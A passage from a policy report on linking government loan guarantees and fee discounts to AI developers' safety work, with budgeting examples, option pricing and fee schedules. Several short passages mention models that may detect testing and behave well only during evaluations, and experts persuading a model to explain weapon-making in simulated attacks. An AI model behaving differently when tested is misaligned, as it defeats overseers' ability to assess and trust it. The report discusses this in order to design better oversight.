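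A baseline can be a share of research spending or an absolute sum, and the two favour different companies. A developer that spends $500 million of a $10 billion research budget on safety spends 5 percent, while a smaller one that spends $60 million of $400 million spends 15 percent. The larger sum probably produces more research that other companies can use, while the larger share suggests that a company's precautions are keeping up with what it builds. A developer can also raise its share without any new safety work by moving some non-safety research out of the research budget.

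### Computing power and the OpenAI pledge

OpenAI's experience suggests that computing power is no easier to verify than money, even though a company has a limited number of chips and records of what runs on them. In July 2023 OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and set up a Superalignment team to do it.

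About six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received that computing power. It got far less, through an ordinary budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Quartz adds that the company's leaders reportedly turned down the team's requests for chips several times. One source said OpenAI had never made clear whether it meant 20 percent in each of the four years or 5 percent a year. After the team's two leaders resigned in May 2024, OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into wider research, according to a Bloomberg report that Goldman (2024) cites.

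Arbel puts the team's actual allocation at 1 to 2 percent, a figure that apparently comes from a New Yorker investigation summarised in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. The figure is hard to compare with the pledge because OpenAI's computing capacity grew about threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, 5 percent of the company's mid-2023 computing power would have been less than 2 percent of what it had a year later, and 20 percent would have been nearly 7 percent. Fortune's sources say the team got much less than it expected, but a lender trying to enforce the pledge would still have struggled to prove a breach. An enforceable pledge would need to specify the chips it covers, the amount due each year and who may inspect the records.

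Current data on safety spending is limited. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic said safety took 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one sample week in July 2026, and 12 percent of the part used for AI-driven research. The reported share therefore depends on which computing power is counted. Gan notes that the 6 percent relies on best-effort labels and that Anthropic manages its computing power as one pool, without assessing each workload. He also cites a 2024 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues that at least a third of AI research budgets should go to safety and ethical use.

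Anthropic's draft prospectus for its share sale gave no figure for safety research spending, but the computing part can be roughly estimated. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports $8.95 billion of computing and infrastructure costs in the first half of 2026, and Gan calculates that at least 73 percent of computing spending was not for serving paying customers. If safety research took 6 percent of that 73 percent, it cost about $390 million in six months, excluding salaries. The true figure could be quite different, because the 73 percent includes free users and the company's internal use, and the July week may not have been typical.

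OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, according to Epoch AI. The 50-basis-point discount on $30 billion of debt in the earlier example would save a developer $150 million a year, or 0.3 percent of OpenAI's computing bill. That saving could pay for many auditors and security engineers, but not for moving a large share of OpenAI's computing power to safety work.

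Counting staff does not account for their experience. Fortune (2024) named eight of the safety researchers who had left OpenAI, including John Schulman, a co-founder. A company that replaced eight experienced researchers with eight new graduates would report the same headcount.

A programme that pays only for inputs also leaves out some of the most expensive precautions. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful model over security concerns. The delay may have cost the company a great deal, but it would not appear as safety spending, so the programme would not reward it.

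### Where extra computing power would come from

A developer that moves computing power into safety has to take it from something else. Gan models a company that initially devotes 50 percent of its chips to research that makes its models stronger, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to serving customers. Over 18 months, its models go from automating coding to outperforming top human experts, and the danger that people lose control of them grows.

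In the model, the danger at any moment is

[h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress] × e^(−S)

Here F is how capable the models are, h is the danger of having models in use, and k is the danger of each further gain in capability. S is the accumulated knowledge from safety research, and adding 0.69 to S halves the danger. Half of the initial learning needs no dedicated computing power, because the company learns from studying models already in use. The other half has diminishing returns to computing power, so doubling safety's share of it from 5 to 10 percent speeds up total learning by only about a fifth. If that is roughly right, a government that paid in proportion to inputs would get less for each extra dollar.

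If the extra computing power is taken from serving customers, stronger models arrive on schedule but customers get less service in the meantime. If it is taken from capability research, progress slows, which gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability. But the company also spends longer at each dangerous level, and customers wait longer for better models.

Computing power for safety work can come from customers' share or from capability research. Which choice leaves customers better off depends on how much computing power they could use once capability research is finished. Gan's funding threshold is 63.5 percent of the company's chips. If customers could use more than that, they lose less when the computing power comes from their share. If they could use less, some should also come from capability research.

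His main result assumes that customers can lose services worth up to 11.5 percent of what they would have received over the 18 months. Moving computing power from customers to safety, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial danger was lower. More than a third of all computing power goes to safety at first, and the share then falls. Also allowing cuts to capability research lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than one additional percentage point.

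These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of the real danger. The 75 percent and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the productivity of safety research to match the group's judgement about slower development. His model has a single company with no profit motive of its own, represents rivals only as a 12-month limit on delay, and assumes the regulator can see and control how the company uses its chips. The choice between customers and capability research is also sensitive to how the company divides its computing power. It switches to capability research if that research takes more than 64 percent, and Anthropic may already be above that level.

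Either source could cost a developer revenue that its lenders are counting on. Taking computing power from paying customers reduces sales now, and slowing research reduces them later. The Indian Express reports that, according to Anthropic's draft prospectus, the company needs a steady series of new models to stay competitive. The scenario also supports offering larger discounts in a loan's early years, because safety knowledge gained early protects against more of the later danger.

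### Work that customers already reward

Developers do a good deal of safety work because customers will pay for it. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider that sells several competing businesses access to a language model. In his example, the businesses are travel agencies, and an agency's reputation suffers if its chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. Agencies will therefore pay more for a model that makes fewer such mistakes, which gives the provider a reason to improve it even if nobody blames the provider for the mistakes.

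The provider may still do too little, because it bargains over fees with each agency and keeps only part of the value it creates. Suppose $10 million of safety training would save the agencies $15 million. A provider that captured half the saving would get back $7.5 million, so it would not do the training. The agencies would gain by paying for it together, but each negotiates alone. Competition among the agencies pushes safety spending up instead. Tsoy finds that they generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits.

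In his model, each agency adds its own safety training to the provider's until it reaches the level it wants. If a subsidy leads the provider to do more, the agencies do less, and the total stays the same until the provider does so much that the agencies stop adding any. A credit programme could therefore raise a developer's safety spending by $50 million without making its customers' chatbots any safer.

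Tsoy's model covers ordinary errors, which become predictably rarer as companies add training data, but not catastrophes. A travel agency will pay for fewer wrong answers about bookings, but it has little reason to pay for protection against a thief who steals the AI model and uses it to attack a power grid, because the damage would fall mostly on strangers. Lenders won't pay for much of that protection either. Even if Tsoy is right that providers underinvest in reliability, public money will usually do more good preventing catastrophes.

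Many kinds of work serve both safety and commercial purposes, and the two are probably hardest to separate in training from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give answers like the ones they preferred. Tsoy counts this as safety work because it can teach a model to refuse to help with misconduct. It also makes a chatbot more pleasant and useful, so any company selling one would do it anyway. A programme could reasonably exclude it, apart from narrow work such as training a model to refuse to help with biological weapons.

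Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal calculations. It might reveal that a model has hidden goals, or show engineers why a model is bad at arithmetic and help them build a stronger one. Arbel points out that when a developer publishes a breakthrough in this field, it cannot stop competitors from using it. Developers therefore have less commercial reason to publish such work than to keep it private, so published research is the better candidate for support.

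Cybersecurity spending is easier to divide. A developer will pay to protect its models from ordinary thieves and competitors, because the models are its most valuable property. Keeping out a hostile state costs far more, and much of the benefit goes to the public. The government could pay the difference in cost between the two levels of security.

A useful test in each of these cases is whether a developer that cared nothing about catastrophe would do the work anyway. If it would, the spending is probably not additional, and the government has little reason to pay for it, whatever the developer calls it. Applying the test often requires judgement.

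Getting that judgement wrong can lead to a much worse result, at least in Gan's scenario, where a regulator must fix the shares of computing power before knowing how safety research works. With the 11.5 percent limit on lost services, the regulator's choice is within 0.15 percentage points of the best available if safety work does not advance capability, but can be almost 6 points worse if it does.

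### Practices

Paying for practices avoids some of these accounting problems. An inspector can check whether outsiders tested a model before its release, whether the developer fixed the faults they found, and how many employees can copy the model. Developers that do all this earn the same discount however much they spend, whereas paying for inputs rewards a developer for spending more than the work requires.

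A developer can still spend money on testing without making its model safer. It can hire a lenient auditor, give testers two days with a weaker version of the model, or change nothing in response to their report. To prevent this, the government could choose the testers and set a minimum period of access to the version the developer plans to release. It could also withhold the discount until the developer has dealt with any serious fault.

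Practices also need a baseline. According to Gan, the six AI and chip companies that signed a White House accord in September 2026 agreed to monitor their models and have independent auditors assess their controls. Paying one of them just to hire an auditor would reward it for what it had already promised to do. The government could instead pay for computing power for safety research, since the accord sets no amount, or for more access than an ordinary audit involves.

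A list of approved practices can also go out of date during a five-year loan. Arbel admits that nobody yet knows how to make today's models safe in many respects. If the list were fixed at signing, the developer could end up paying for tests that no longer found any problems. Regular updates would avoid that, but the developer would then borrow without knowing exactly what the government would later require.

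### Results

If the government paid for results, developers could choose the cheapest way to achieve them. The most important result is avoiding a catastrophe, but a clean record is weak evidence that a company has been careful, so paying for one would mostly reward luck. In the earlier ten-year example, a developer that skipped the safety work would get through its seven dangerous years without a bankrupting accident about 81 percent of the time, compared with about 93 percent for one that did the work.

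A discount could instead depend on a model's score on a safety benchmark, a standard set of test questions or tasks. But Arbel reports that studies have found many of these scores rise with a model's general ability, and warns that developers can misleadingly present progress in capabilities as progress in safety. A model may do better on a test that penalises false statements, for example, simply because it knows more facts. A developer could then earn a discount just by releasing a stronger model, which might be more dangerous in other ways.

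The government could correct for this by comparing each model only with others of similar ability and paying for the difference in their safety scores. There may be only three or four such models at the frontier, which is too few for a reliable comparison.

Models may also behave differently when someone is testing them. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic warns investors in its draft prospectus that a model's potential to detect that it is being tested is a "significant limitation" on the company's ability to assess safety. A developer could receive the full discount for a model that behaves well only during tests.

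Paying developers for low incident counts is no better, because a developer that monitors its models closely will find more problems than one that doesn't. It would be safer to reward developers for reporting incidents promptly and to check whether they fix the cause.

Simulated attacks are more promising. The government could hire experts to try to steal a decoy file from the developer's most protected computers, or to persuade its model to explain how to make a weapon, and base the discount on how long the developer's defences held. Relabelling a team would not earn the developer a larger discount, and most of its customers would never have paid for that level of protection. The experts can test only the attacks they think of, and they would need to change their methods each year so that developers could not prepare for the same test.

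## Choosing the instrument and working out its cost

Once a government has chosen the safety work it wants, such as defences that hold up in a simulated attack, it can use credit to reward that work in six ways. It can lend directly to the developer, guarantee all of a bank's loan, or guarantee only part of it. It can also cut the fee on a guarantee, pay some of the developer's interest, or cancel part of a debt once the developer has done the work.

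| Instrument | Who loses if the developer defaults | When the developer benefits | What goes into the budget at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct loan | Government | Each year, through lower interest | The sum lent, minus expected repayments and interest |
| Full guarantee | Government | Each year, through lower interest minus the fee | Expected payments to the lender, minus fees |
| Partial guarantee | Government and lender | The same, but the interest rate falls less | The government's share of expected losses, minus fees |
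| Fee reduction | As in the underlying guarantee | Each year it qualifies | The lost fees |
| Interest subsidy alone | Lender | At each interest payment | The expected subsidy payments |
| Partly forgivable loan | Government | When the government cancels part of the debt | The cost of the loan plus the expected cancellation |

For loans and guarantees, the last column uses the definitions in the U.S. Code's *Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990*, under which an agency converts each expected payment to its present value. *Budgeting and the Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990*, by House Budget Committee Democrats, explains that credit is harder to budget for than a grant because these payments can come quarterly, yearly or in one lump sum at the end. But the method treats a direct loan and a guarantee equally if they have the same expected cost.

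The Act's definition of cost leaves out administrative expenses, so an AI programme would need a separate budget for its inspectors. It also leaves out "incidental effects" on the government's other income and spending, such as money saved on disaster relief.

A full guarantee can be almost the same in practice as a direct loan. The US Energy Department can guarantee 100 percent of a loan from the Federal Financing Bank, the Treasury's own lender, and the loan then counts as a direct loan in the budget. The bank can lend any amount for nearly any period, which would help a government that wanted to offer a longer loan than private lenders do.

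An interest subsidy on its own carries the least risk for the government, because if the developer fails, the payments stop and the bank takes the loss. But the bank still charges for that risk, and the subsidy does not help a developer that no bank will lend to.

### A $10 billion guarantee

Suppose a developer borrows $10 billion for seven years and repays the principal at the end. The government guarantees 80 percent of the loan, or $8 billion. Each year the developer has a 3 percent chance of defaulting, always on the last day of the year. In a default, lenders lose 60 percent of the principal, or $6 billion, and the government covers $4.8 billion of that loss. The developer pays its guarantee fee at the start of each year until it defaults or repays. The discount rate, which converts future payments into their value today, is 4 percent. As before, the numbers are invented.

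In the first year the government's expected loss is 3 percent of $4.8 billion, or $144 million. That loss falls at the end of the year, so it is worth about $138 million today. The second year's expected loss is worth about $129 million today, because it comes later and there is a small chance that the developer will already have defaulted. The expected losses for all seven years are worth about $794 million today.

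A fee of 2 percent on the guaranteed $8 billion brings in $160 million on the first day. Over the life of the loan the fees are worth about $918 million, so the government expects to gain $124 million. A safety discount that halves the fee to 1 percent would reduce the value of the fees to $459 million and turn the expected gain into an expected cost of $335 million.

The same calculation works for any loan of this kind:

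q = (1 − p) / (1 + d)

A = 1 + q + q² + … + qⁿ⁻¹

Net cost = G × A × [ℓp / (1 + d) − f]

G is the guaranteed amount, p the yearly chance of default, ℓ the share of principal lost, d the discount rate, n the number of years and f the fee. A is the present value of $1 a year, paid in advance for as long as the loan performs. In this example, A is $5.73. The net cost is zero when the fee equals ℓp / (1 + d), which is 1.73 percent here. This break-even fee is the same for a loan of any length if the yearly risk is constant.

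| | 3% yearly default risk | 6% yearly default risk |
|---|---|---|
| Expected losses | $794 million | $1,461 million |
| Value of a 2% fee | $918 million | $844 million |
| Result with a 2% fee | Gain of $124 million | Cost of $617 million |
| Value of a 1% fee | $459 million | $422 million |
| Result with a 1% fee | Cost of $335 million | Cost of $1,039 million |

At a default risk of 6 percent, neither fee covers the expected losses. The 2 percent fee stops covering them once the risk passes about 3.5 percent, and probably no one can estimate an AI developer's default risk to within half a percentage point.

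Estimates for established programmes move by much more than that. The Congressional Budget Office's *Estimates of the Cost of Federal Credit Programs in 2027* reports that the estimated cost of the Energy Department's Section 1703 loans for new energy technology, as a share of the amount lent, fell by 10.7 percentage points between the 2026 and 2027 projections. The main reason was a lower projected default rate (net of recoveries). An agency that wanted to offer a generous safety discount could therefore make it look affordable by being optimistic about defaults.

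The discount might pay for part of itself if the safety work also made default less likely. But the work would have to cut the yearly default risk from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent to leave the government as well off as it would be with the full fee. Most safety work won't do that, so the discount has to be justified by reductions in public harm that the loan accounts leave out. Frost and Whitney propose that a body with a safety mandate pay the lending agency the $459 million.

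### How much safety the discount can buy

The discount saves the developer 1 percent of $8 billion, or $80 million a year. A developer that cares only about money will therefore accept at most $80 million a year in extra net costs to get it.

Net cost is the cost of the work minus the developer's gain from it. Suppose a security upgrade costs $200 million a year and saves the developer $130 million in expected losses from theft. Its net cost is $70 million, so the discount is enough to induce the full $200 million of spending. If the upgrade saved only $100 million, the discount would be too small and the developer wouldn't buy it. If it saved $210 million, the developer would have bought it anyway, and the government would get nothing for its discount.

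The earlier rough estimate of Anthropic's computing costs for safety research was $390 million for half a year. At that rate, the discount equals about a tenth of one developer's yearly computing bill for safety research, excluding salaries. It is far too small to make a developer give up a profitable model or delay one for six months.

The government could strengthen the incentive by guaranteeing more debt. To cover a net cost of $500 million a year with the same one-point discount, it would have to guarantee $50 billion. The government's expected cost would be about $2.1 billion at the reduced fee, and a default would cost it $30 billion. It could instead pay the developer $500 million a year towards its interest and take on none of the default risk.

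The guarantee lowers the interest rate the lender charges. Suppose it cuts the rate on the $10 billion loan from 8 to 6 percent, saving the developer $200 million a year. The developer is then $40 million a year better off after paying the full fee of $160 million, or $120 million better off after paying the reduced fee. A government could therefore require some basic precautions for any guarantee and further work for the discount. Together, these conditions could induce the developer to take on safety measures with a net cost of up to $120 million a year.

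The timing of the reward also affects its strength. Instead of the yearly discount, the government could promise to cancel $747 million of the debt at the end of year seven if the developer has not defaulted. In the example, both would cost the government $459 million in today's money. But a young company short of cash may value future money much less than a government does. If the company discounts the future at 15 percent a year, and we ignore default, the yearly savings are worth about $383 million to it and the cancellation only about $281 million.

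The advantage of late payment is that in year six the developer still has $747 million to lose by dropping its safety work, compared with $80 million a year under the discount. A modest yearly discount to pay for staff and equipment, combined with some cancellation at the end, may work best.

If the contract provides for cancellation, the agency has to budget for it at the start. If the government changes the terms later, the change counts as a modification under the Credit Reform Act, and the agency must cover the fall in value of the remaining payments. Halving the fee for only the last three years of the example loan would cost about $224 million at the time of the decision. This charge makes it harder for a future administration to give a favoured developer an unearned discount.

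### Who should borrow

The simplest borrower is the developer itself, because the company that signs the loan contract also trains the models. It can promise to test them, and the government can deal with it directly if it breaks the promise. OpenAI has already proposed something close to this. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Urges Trump Administration to Expand Chips Act Incentives for AI Infrastructure* (2025), which cites Bloomberg, in a September 2025 white paper OpenAI called for federal loan guarantees to help AI firms buy American-made chips at scale. Altman later said that OpenAI did not want guarantees for its data centres.

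Lending to the developer also exposes the government to the risks of the whole company. A failed product or a lawsuit could make the developer default even if the chips worked perfectly.

Backing a data-centre company fits better with how AI developers now raise money, though the government would still depend on the developer paying rent to the company. The company may also keep some of the discount. If it saved $80 million a year and lowered the developer's rent by $50 million, the developer would accept at most $50 million of extra net cost. The contract would have to specify how much of the saving the company passes on through lower rent.

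The government could instead finance a dedicated safety project, such as a data centre secure enough to keep out a hostile state's hackers or a laboratory where outside experts test models. An auditor could see what the money had bought, but repayment is a problem. The Energy Department's Title 17 programme, for example, requires a reasonable prospect that the borrower will repay principal and interest. The owner of a secure data centre can charge rent, but research into whether models have hidden goals has no customers, so a developer would have to promise to repay the loan from its other income.

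Cheap credit for the project alone is also a weak incentive. Cutting the interest rate on a $1 billion loan for a safety project by one percentage point saves the developer $10 million a year, which will persuade it to build the project only if it was already close to doing so. The same cut on $8 billion of the developer's ordinary debt, on condition that it builds the project, would save it $80 million a year.

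The best arrangement is probably a loan to the data-centre company, where the large sums are, combined with a contract in which the developer makes the safety promises and receives the discount directly. A dedicated project makes sense for facilities that several developers would share but none would build alone.

### Developers that don't need the loan

All this assumes that the developer wants the guarantee. Suppose a company's credit is so strong that a guarantee would lower its interest rate by only half a percentage point. On a $10 billion loan, it would save $50 million a year in interest but pay $80 million a year in fees, even at the reduced fee rate. It would therefore lose $30 million a year by joining, before spending anything on safety. Even if the government charged no fee, the guarantee could induce the company to take on at most $50 million a year in net safety costs.

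Alphabet and Meta are probably in this position. A developer that can sell shares as easily as Anthropic can could still take a subsidised loan and keep its own cash for something else. But money may not be what limits its safety work. An extra $80 million does little for a company that can't find enough experienced security engineers, or whose managers won't let outsiders inspect an unreleased model.

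If the government charges every developer the same 2 percent fee, those least likely to default will stay away and those most likely to default will apply, because only they save more than the fee. The government then faces a 6 percent default risk after budgeting for 3 percent. It could instead charge each developer according to its risk, but that leaves little room to offer a financially strong company a discount. The programme would have the most influence over developers that struggle to borrow, which are not necessarily the ones with the most dangerous models.

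That influence is still useful, since a developer short of cash may cut its safety team first. And established companies do sometimes take public loans. The Department of Energy's *Learn more about Loans* lists a July 2026 deal of up to $3.26 billion for AEP Texas, an electricity company, to strengthen the state's grid.

### Treasury rates or market prices

The $124 million gain in the example depends on the discounting method, which economists and budget officials dispute. The calculation discounted future cash flows at 4 percent, the assumed rate on US Treasury securities. The Credit Reform Act requires discounting at Treasury rates. The rival method, fair value, prices the guarantee at what a private investor would charge to take it on.

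The two methods give different estimates because of market risk, the risk that many borrowers fail at once in a bad economy. Investors charge extra for bearing it because the losses come when they can least afford them. CBO estimates that all the federal loans and guarantees planned for 2027 would save the government $15.3 billion at Treasury rates and cost it $51.9 billion at fair value. For loans to businesses, the official method puts the average cost at 0.1 percent of the amount lent, while the fair-value method puts it at 8.4 percent.

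For business loans, CBO projects losses using the loss rate, which is the default rate multiplied by the share of the loan that the lender can't recover. It then multiplies the projected losses by a factor that reflects what investors charge for market risk, and discounts the result at Treasury rates. With a factor of 1.5, the $794 million of expected losses in the example would become $1,191 million. The guarantee would then cost $273 million with the full fee and $732 million with the discounted fee. Any factor above about 1.16 would eliminate the gain from the full fee.

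The factor is uncertain. When CBO raised or lowered it by 0.5, the fair-value cost of all business loans ranged from $15.4 billion to $22.5 billion. Nobody has a long record of AI loans from which to estimate the factor for AI developers, but it should probably be high because they are most likely to fail in a general collapse of technology investment, when tax revenue would also be falling.

Supporters of fair value argue that taxpayers bear this risk whether or not the budget shows it. CBO calls fair-value estimates more comprehensive. *Hidden Liabilities*, by the National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns against deficits, shows how far apart the two methods can be. For 2023, official accounting gave a saving of $41.1 billion, while fair value gave a cost of $51.1 billion.

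The case for Treasury rates is that they are what the government pays to borrow. A fair-value budget would include a charge for risk that the government never pays in cash, so a loan programme could look more expensive than a grant programme that would cost taxpayers the same on average. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Credit Programs* also notes that a switch to fair value could raise borrowing costs for those the programmes serve.

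Fair value seems the better guide for the decision on AI, even if the official budget keeps using the other method. An estimate that leaves out the worst part of the risk will make guaranteeing a developer's debt look like a better use of public risk than it is. CBO points out that a guarantee with a true profit at market prices should be rare, because a private company could offer the same terms and keep the profit. An agency that claims its AI guarantees will make money should therefore be able to explain why no private company is selling them.

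Neither method counts the full guaranteed sum as the cost. The Atlanta Fed's *How Much Do Guarantees and Bailouts Cost Government* (2024), by the MIT finance professor Deborah Lucas, finds that loan guarantees during the Covid-19 pandemic cost governments in advanced economies $330 billion, or about 8 percent of the more than $4 trillion they could have lost. She also finds that public support mainly benefits existing debt holders at the onset of a crisis, while in normal times it benefits borrowers by making their funding cheaper. A guarantee announced after an AI developer is in trouble would thus mostly rescue its lenders and would come too late to influence its safety work.

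### A guarantee as an option

The example also assumed that the developer's default risk is fixed, but the developer can change it. Suppose a company owes $10 billion, all of it guaranteed, and its managers have to choose between two strategies that would each leave it with average assets of $14 billion. The cautious one has equal chances of leaving it with $12 billion or $16 billion, and the bold one has equal chances of leaving it with $4 billion or $24 billion.

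With the cautious strategy, the company can always pay its debt, and its owners keep $4 billion on average. With the bold strategy, the owners get nothing half the time and $14 billion the other half, an average of $7 billion. The guarantor pays $6 billion half the time, an average of $3 billion, which accounts for all of the owners' extra $3 billion.

Merton (1977), in *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees*, showed how to put a price on this. Suppose a company owes D on a fixed date and its assets are then worth V. If V is at least D, the guarantor pays nothing. Otherwise it pays D − V. A put option, which is the right to sell something at a fixed price, pays out in just the same way. In effect, the guarantee gives lenders the right to sell the company's assets to the government for the amount of the debt. The formula for pricing options therefore also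 prices the guarantee:

Value = D × e^(−rT) × N(−d₂) − V × N(−d₁)

d₁ = [ln(V/D) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T)

d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

In this formula V is the assets' value today, r the risk-free interest rate and T the number of years. N(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and σ is the assets' volatility, a measure of how widely their value swings in a year. If r is 4 percent and a company with $20 billion of assets must pay $10 billion in seven years, a full guarantee is worth about $1.16 billion at 40 percent volatility and about $2.73 billion at 60 percent.

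If the fee stayed the same, this company's owners would gain about $1.6 billion at the government's expense by taking bigger risks, more than three times the value of the safety discount in the earlier example. A developer could earn the discount by hiring testers and still become a worse credit risk by betting everything on one very large model. The fee should therefore rise with the company's financial risk as well as fall with its safety work, and the contract should limit how much other debt the company can take on.

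Option pricing has been standard in finance for decades, and the Kansas City Fed's *A Method for Estimating the Price of Stablecoin Insurance* applies Merton's option-pricing formula to stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value. The formula suits AI developers less well. It assumes that asset values move smoothly, but a developer could lose most of its value overnight after a serious accident or the theft of its best model. It also requires an estimate of volatility, which nobody can observe directly for a private company. And it leaves out the developer's wish to borrow again, which may keep the developer paying in bad times and so make the guarantee cheaper than the formula implies. The formula is more useful for showing the direction of the incentives than for setting a fee.

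### The Energy Department's loans

The Department of Energy runs the closest large example of such a programme. Its lending office's mission includes helping to "win the AI race", according to the *Energy Dominance Financing FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. The office's Title 17 programme finances energy projects, and none of its four categories covers AI models. The programme offers either fully guaranteed loans from the Federal Financing Bank or partial guarantees of commercial debt.

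Several of its terms would suit an AI programme. Borrowers' fees are meant to cover all administrative costs, which the department puts at $59 million for 2027, with 115 staff. The department may not let other lenders be repaid ahead of it. The law also provides for borrowers to pay the credit subsidy cost themselves, though not with other federally guaranteed money. An AI programme could require developers to pay that cost unless they met a safety standard, in which case the government would pay it. But this would reward developers on the first day, when they had done the least to earn it.

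By September 2025, Title 17 borrowers had received $29 billion and the programme had lost nearly $1 billion, or 3 percent of the money paid out. For the whole lending office, the Department of Energy reported $1.03 billion of actual and estimated losses by June 2026 on $52.8 billion paid out, or about 2 percent. In the AI example, expected losses are about 10 percent of the guaranteed amount.

The record is good but far from complete, because borrowers had repaid only about a third of the principal and much of the lending is new. Total loans and guarantees issued rose from $94.0 billion to $126.3 billion in the nine months to June 2026. CBO, which counts market risk, estimates that the roughly $76 billion of Title 17 direct loans planned for 2027 will cost $7.1 billion.

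The office also claims a "net impact" of $5.87 billion in the government's favour, which is the $6.9 billion of interest that borrowers have paid minus the losses. According to a note in the Department of Energy's *Portfolio*, which gives the figures for the previous September, the interest figure does not subtract what it cost the Treasury to borrow the money.

Congress has still kept expanding the Department of Energy's loan programme. Foundation for American Innovation's *How to Unleash American Energy Dominance Financing* (2025) welcomes a July 2025 law that allows up to $250 billion of guarantees through 2028, arguing that some energy technology is too risky for private lenders alone. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *DOE Loan Programs* that earlier laws had raised the programme's lending authority to more than $400 billion,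 and called for better reviews of applications. If energy loans strain the reviewers, an AI programme would strain them more, because they would have to judge a developer's safety work as well as its finances.

The Energy Department has asked Congress for $200 million for 2027 to cover the expected cost of loans for advanced nuclear reactors. The discounted AI guarantee in the example costs $335 million on a $10 billion loan, so at that rate $200 million would support about $6 billion of AI loans. The safety discounts on those loans would be worth $48 million a year under the example's terms.

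### The CHIPS Act

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises American chip factories, shows how a government can attach conditions about conduct to its funding. Companies that took awards had to agree to limit the expansion of their chipmaking in China and other "countries of concern" for ten years, and the Commerce Department could demand the money back if they broke the agreement. Applicants for more than $150 million also had to plan child care for their workers and share part of any profits far above their forecasts.

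These conditions are easier to check than most AI safety work. A new factory in China is hard to hide, and accountants can compare profits with a forecast. The closest AI equivalents are promises that an inspector can easily verify, such as giving outside testers access to a model for thirty days before release.

Chip companies accepted these conditions mostly in return for grants. The Act also allowed $75 billion of loans and guarantees, but the government had distributed only $5.5 billion by January 2025, according to Commerce Department figures cited by PYMNTS. Slow approvals may explain part of the shortfall. Companies offered a grant and a tax credit also probably saw little reason to take on more debt, and an AI developer with the same choice would probably see little reason to either.

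## Linking the fee to a safety rating

In the earlier example, the government guarantees $8 billion of a developer's $10 billion loan and charges a fee of between 1 and 2 percent. An independent rater could score the developer's safety work each year, and the score would determine where in that range the fee falls. Banks have made loans on this principle since 2017, mostly with environmental targets and very small discounts. An AI programme could afford larger discounts, but it would have to rely on much weaker ratings.

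### A schedule for the $10 billion loan

The lending agency should appoint the rater before it signs the loan. The rater gives a score from 0 to 100, based on practices an inspector can check and on how well the developer's defences hold up in simulated attacks. The contract sets out the fee for each score.

| Grade | Score | Fee | Yearly fee on $8 billion | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 or more | 1.00% | $80 million | $80 million |
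| B | 70–79 | 1.25% | $100 million | $60 million |
| C | 60–69 | 1.50% | $120 million | $40 million |
| D | 50–59 | 1.75% | $140 million | $20 million |
| E | Below 50, or no rating | 2.00% | $160 million | None |

A single score can hide a serious weakness. A developer with excellent audits and a conscientious board might score 75 even though a competent hacker could copy its best model. The contract should therefore set a few minimum standards. For example, a developer that fails the simulated theft should get no better than a D, whatever its total score.

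The agency could model its yearly timetable on sustainability-linked loans, whose interest rates depend on whether the borrower meets environmental or social targets. For *Private Debt for Public Good*, Cuttino read 131 American loan agreements signed by the end of 2021 and found that many used nearly identical wording. The borrower reports its results once a year, the price typically changes five business days later, and the change lapses when the next report is due.

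In an AI loan, the fee would return to 2 percent if the developer had no new rating by the due date. That would cost a developer with an A rating about $219,000 a day, so it would have little reason to delay inspectors. If the rater caused the delay, the old rating could remain valid for another sixty days.

An incident, such as the theft of a model, should lead to a new rating within perhaps thirty days. It should not raise the fee automatically, because a developer that stood to lose up to $80 million a year would be tempted to hide the incident. Concealment should be treated more harshly. A developer rated A that hid a theft for six months could have to repay the $40 million it saved in that time. Sustainability-linked loans already have a milder version of this rule, which typically gives a borrower that underpaid because of an error in its report ten days to make up the difference.

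Developers also need a way to challenge mistakes. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors without influencing the auditor's conclusions. The agency could allow twenty days for corrections before a grade takes effect. After that, the developer could appeal to a second rater. It would pay the new fee during the appeal and get a refund with interest if it won. If it kept paying the old fee instead, a developer that had dropped from A to C could save $20 million by dragging out the appeal for six months.

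### Steps or a sliding scale

Under this schedule, a developer that improves from 69 to 70 saves $20 million a year, while one that improves from 61 to 69 saves nothing. Suppose each extra point costs the developer $4 million a year, net of its own gains from the work.

| Starting score | Yearly cost of reaching 70 | Yearly saving | Worth doing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 | $4 million | $20 million | Yes |
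| 66 | $16 million | $20 million | Yes |
| 64 | $24 million | $20 million | No |
| 61 | $36 million | $20 million | No |

The developer rated 64 has an incentive to let its rating fall to 60, because it would save $16 million a year on safety work and pay the same fee.

A sliding scale has no such edges. If the fee fell evenly from 2 percent at a score of 40 to 1 percent at 80, each point gained in that range would save the developer $2 million a year. Since each point costs $4 million, the sliding scale in this example would produce no improvement. The steps would produce some from developers that happened to be near an edge.

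The sliding scale does better when early improvements cost less than later ones, which is probably the usual case. Suppose points 61 to 66 cost $1.5 million each and points 67 to 70 cost $3 million each. Getting from 60 to 70 then costs $21 million, so a developer at 60 won't start improving under the stepped fee. Under the sliding scale, it will improve to 66 and stop.

Steps also magnify the rater's mistakes. Rating a developer 69 when it deserves 70 costs it $20 million a year under the steps and $2 million under the sliding scale. A developer close to a cutoff may find it cheaper to dispute its rating than to improve its safety.

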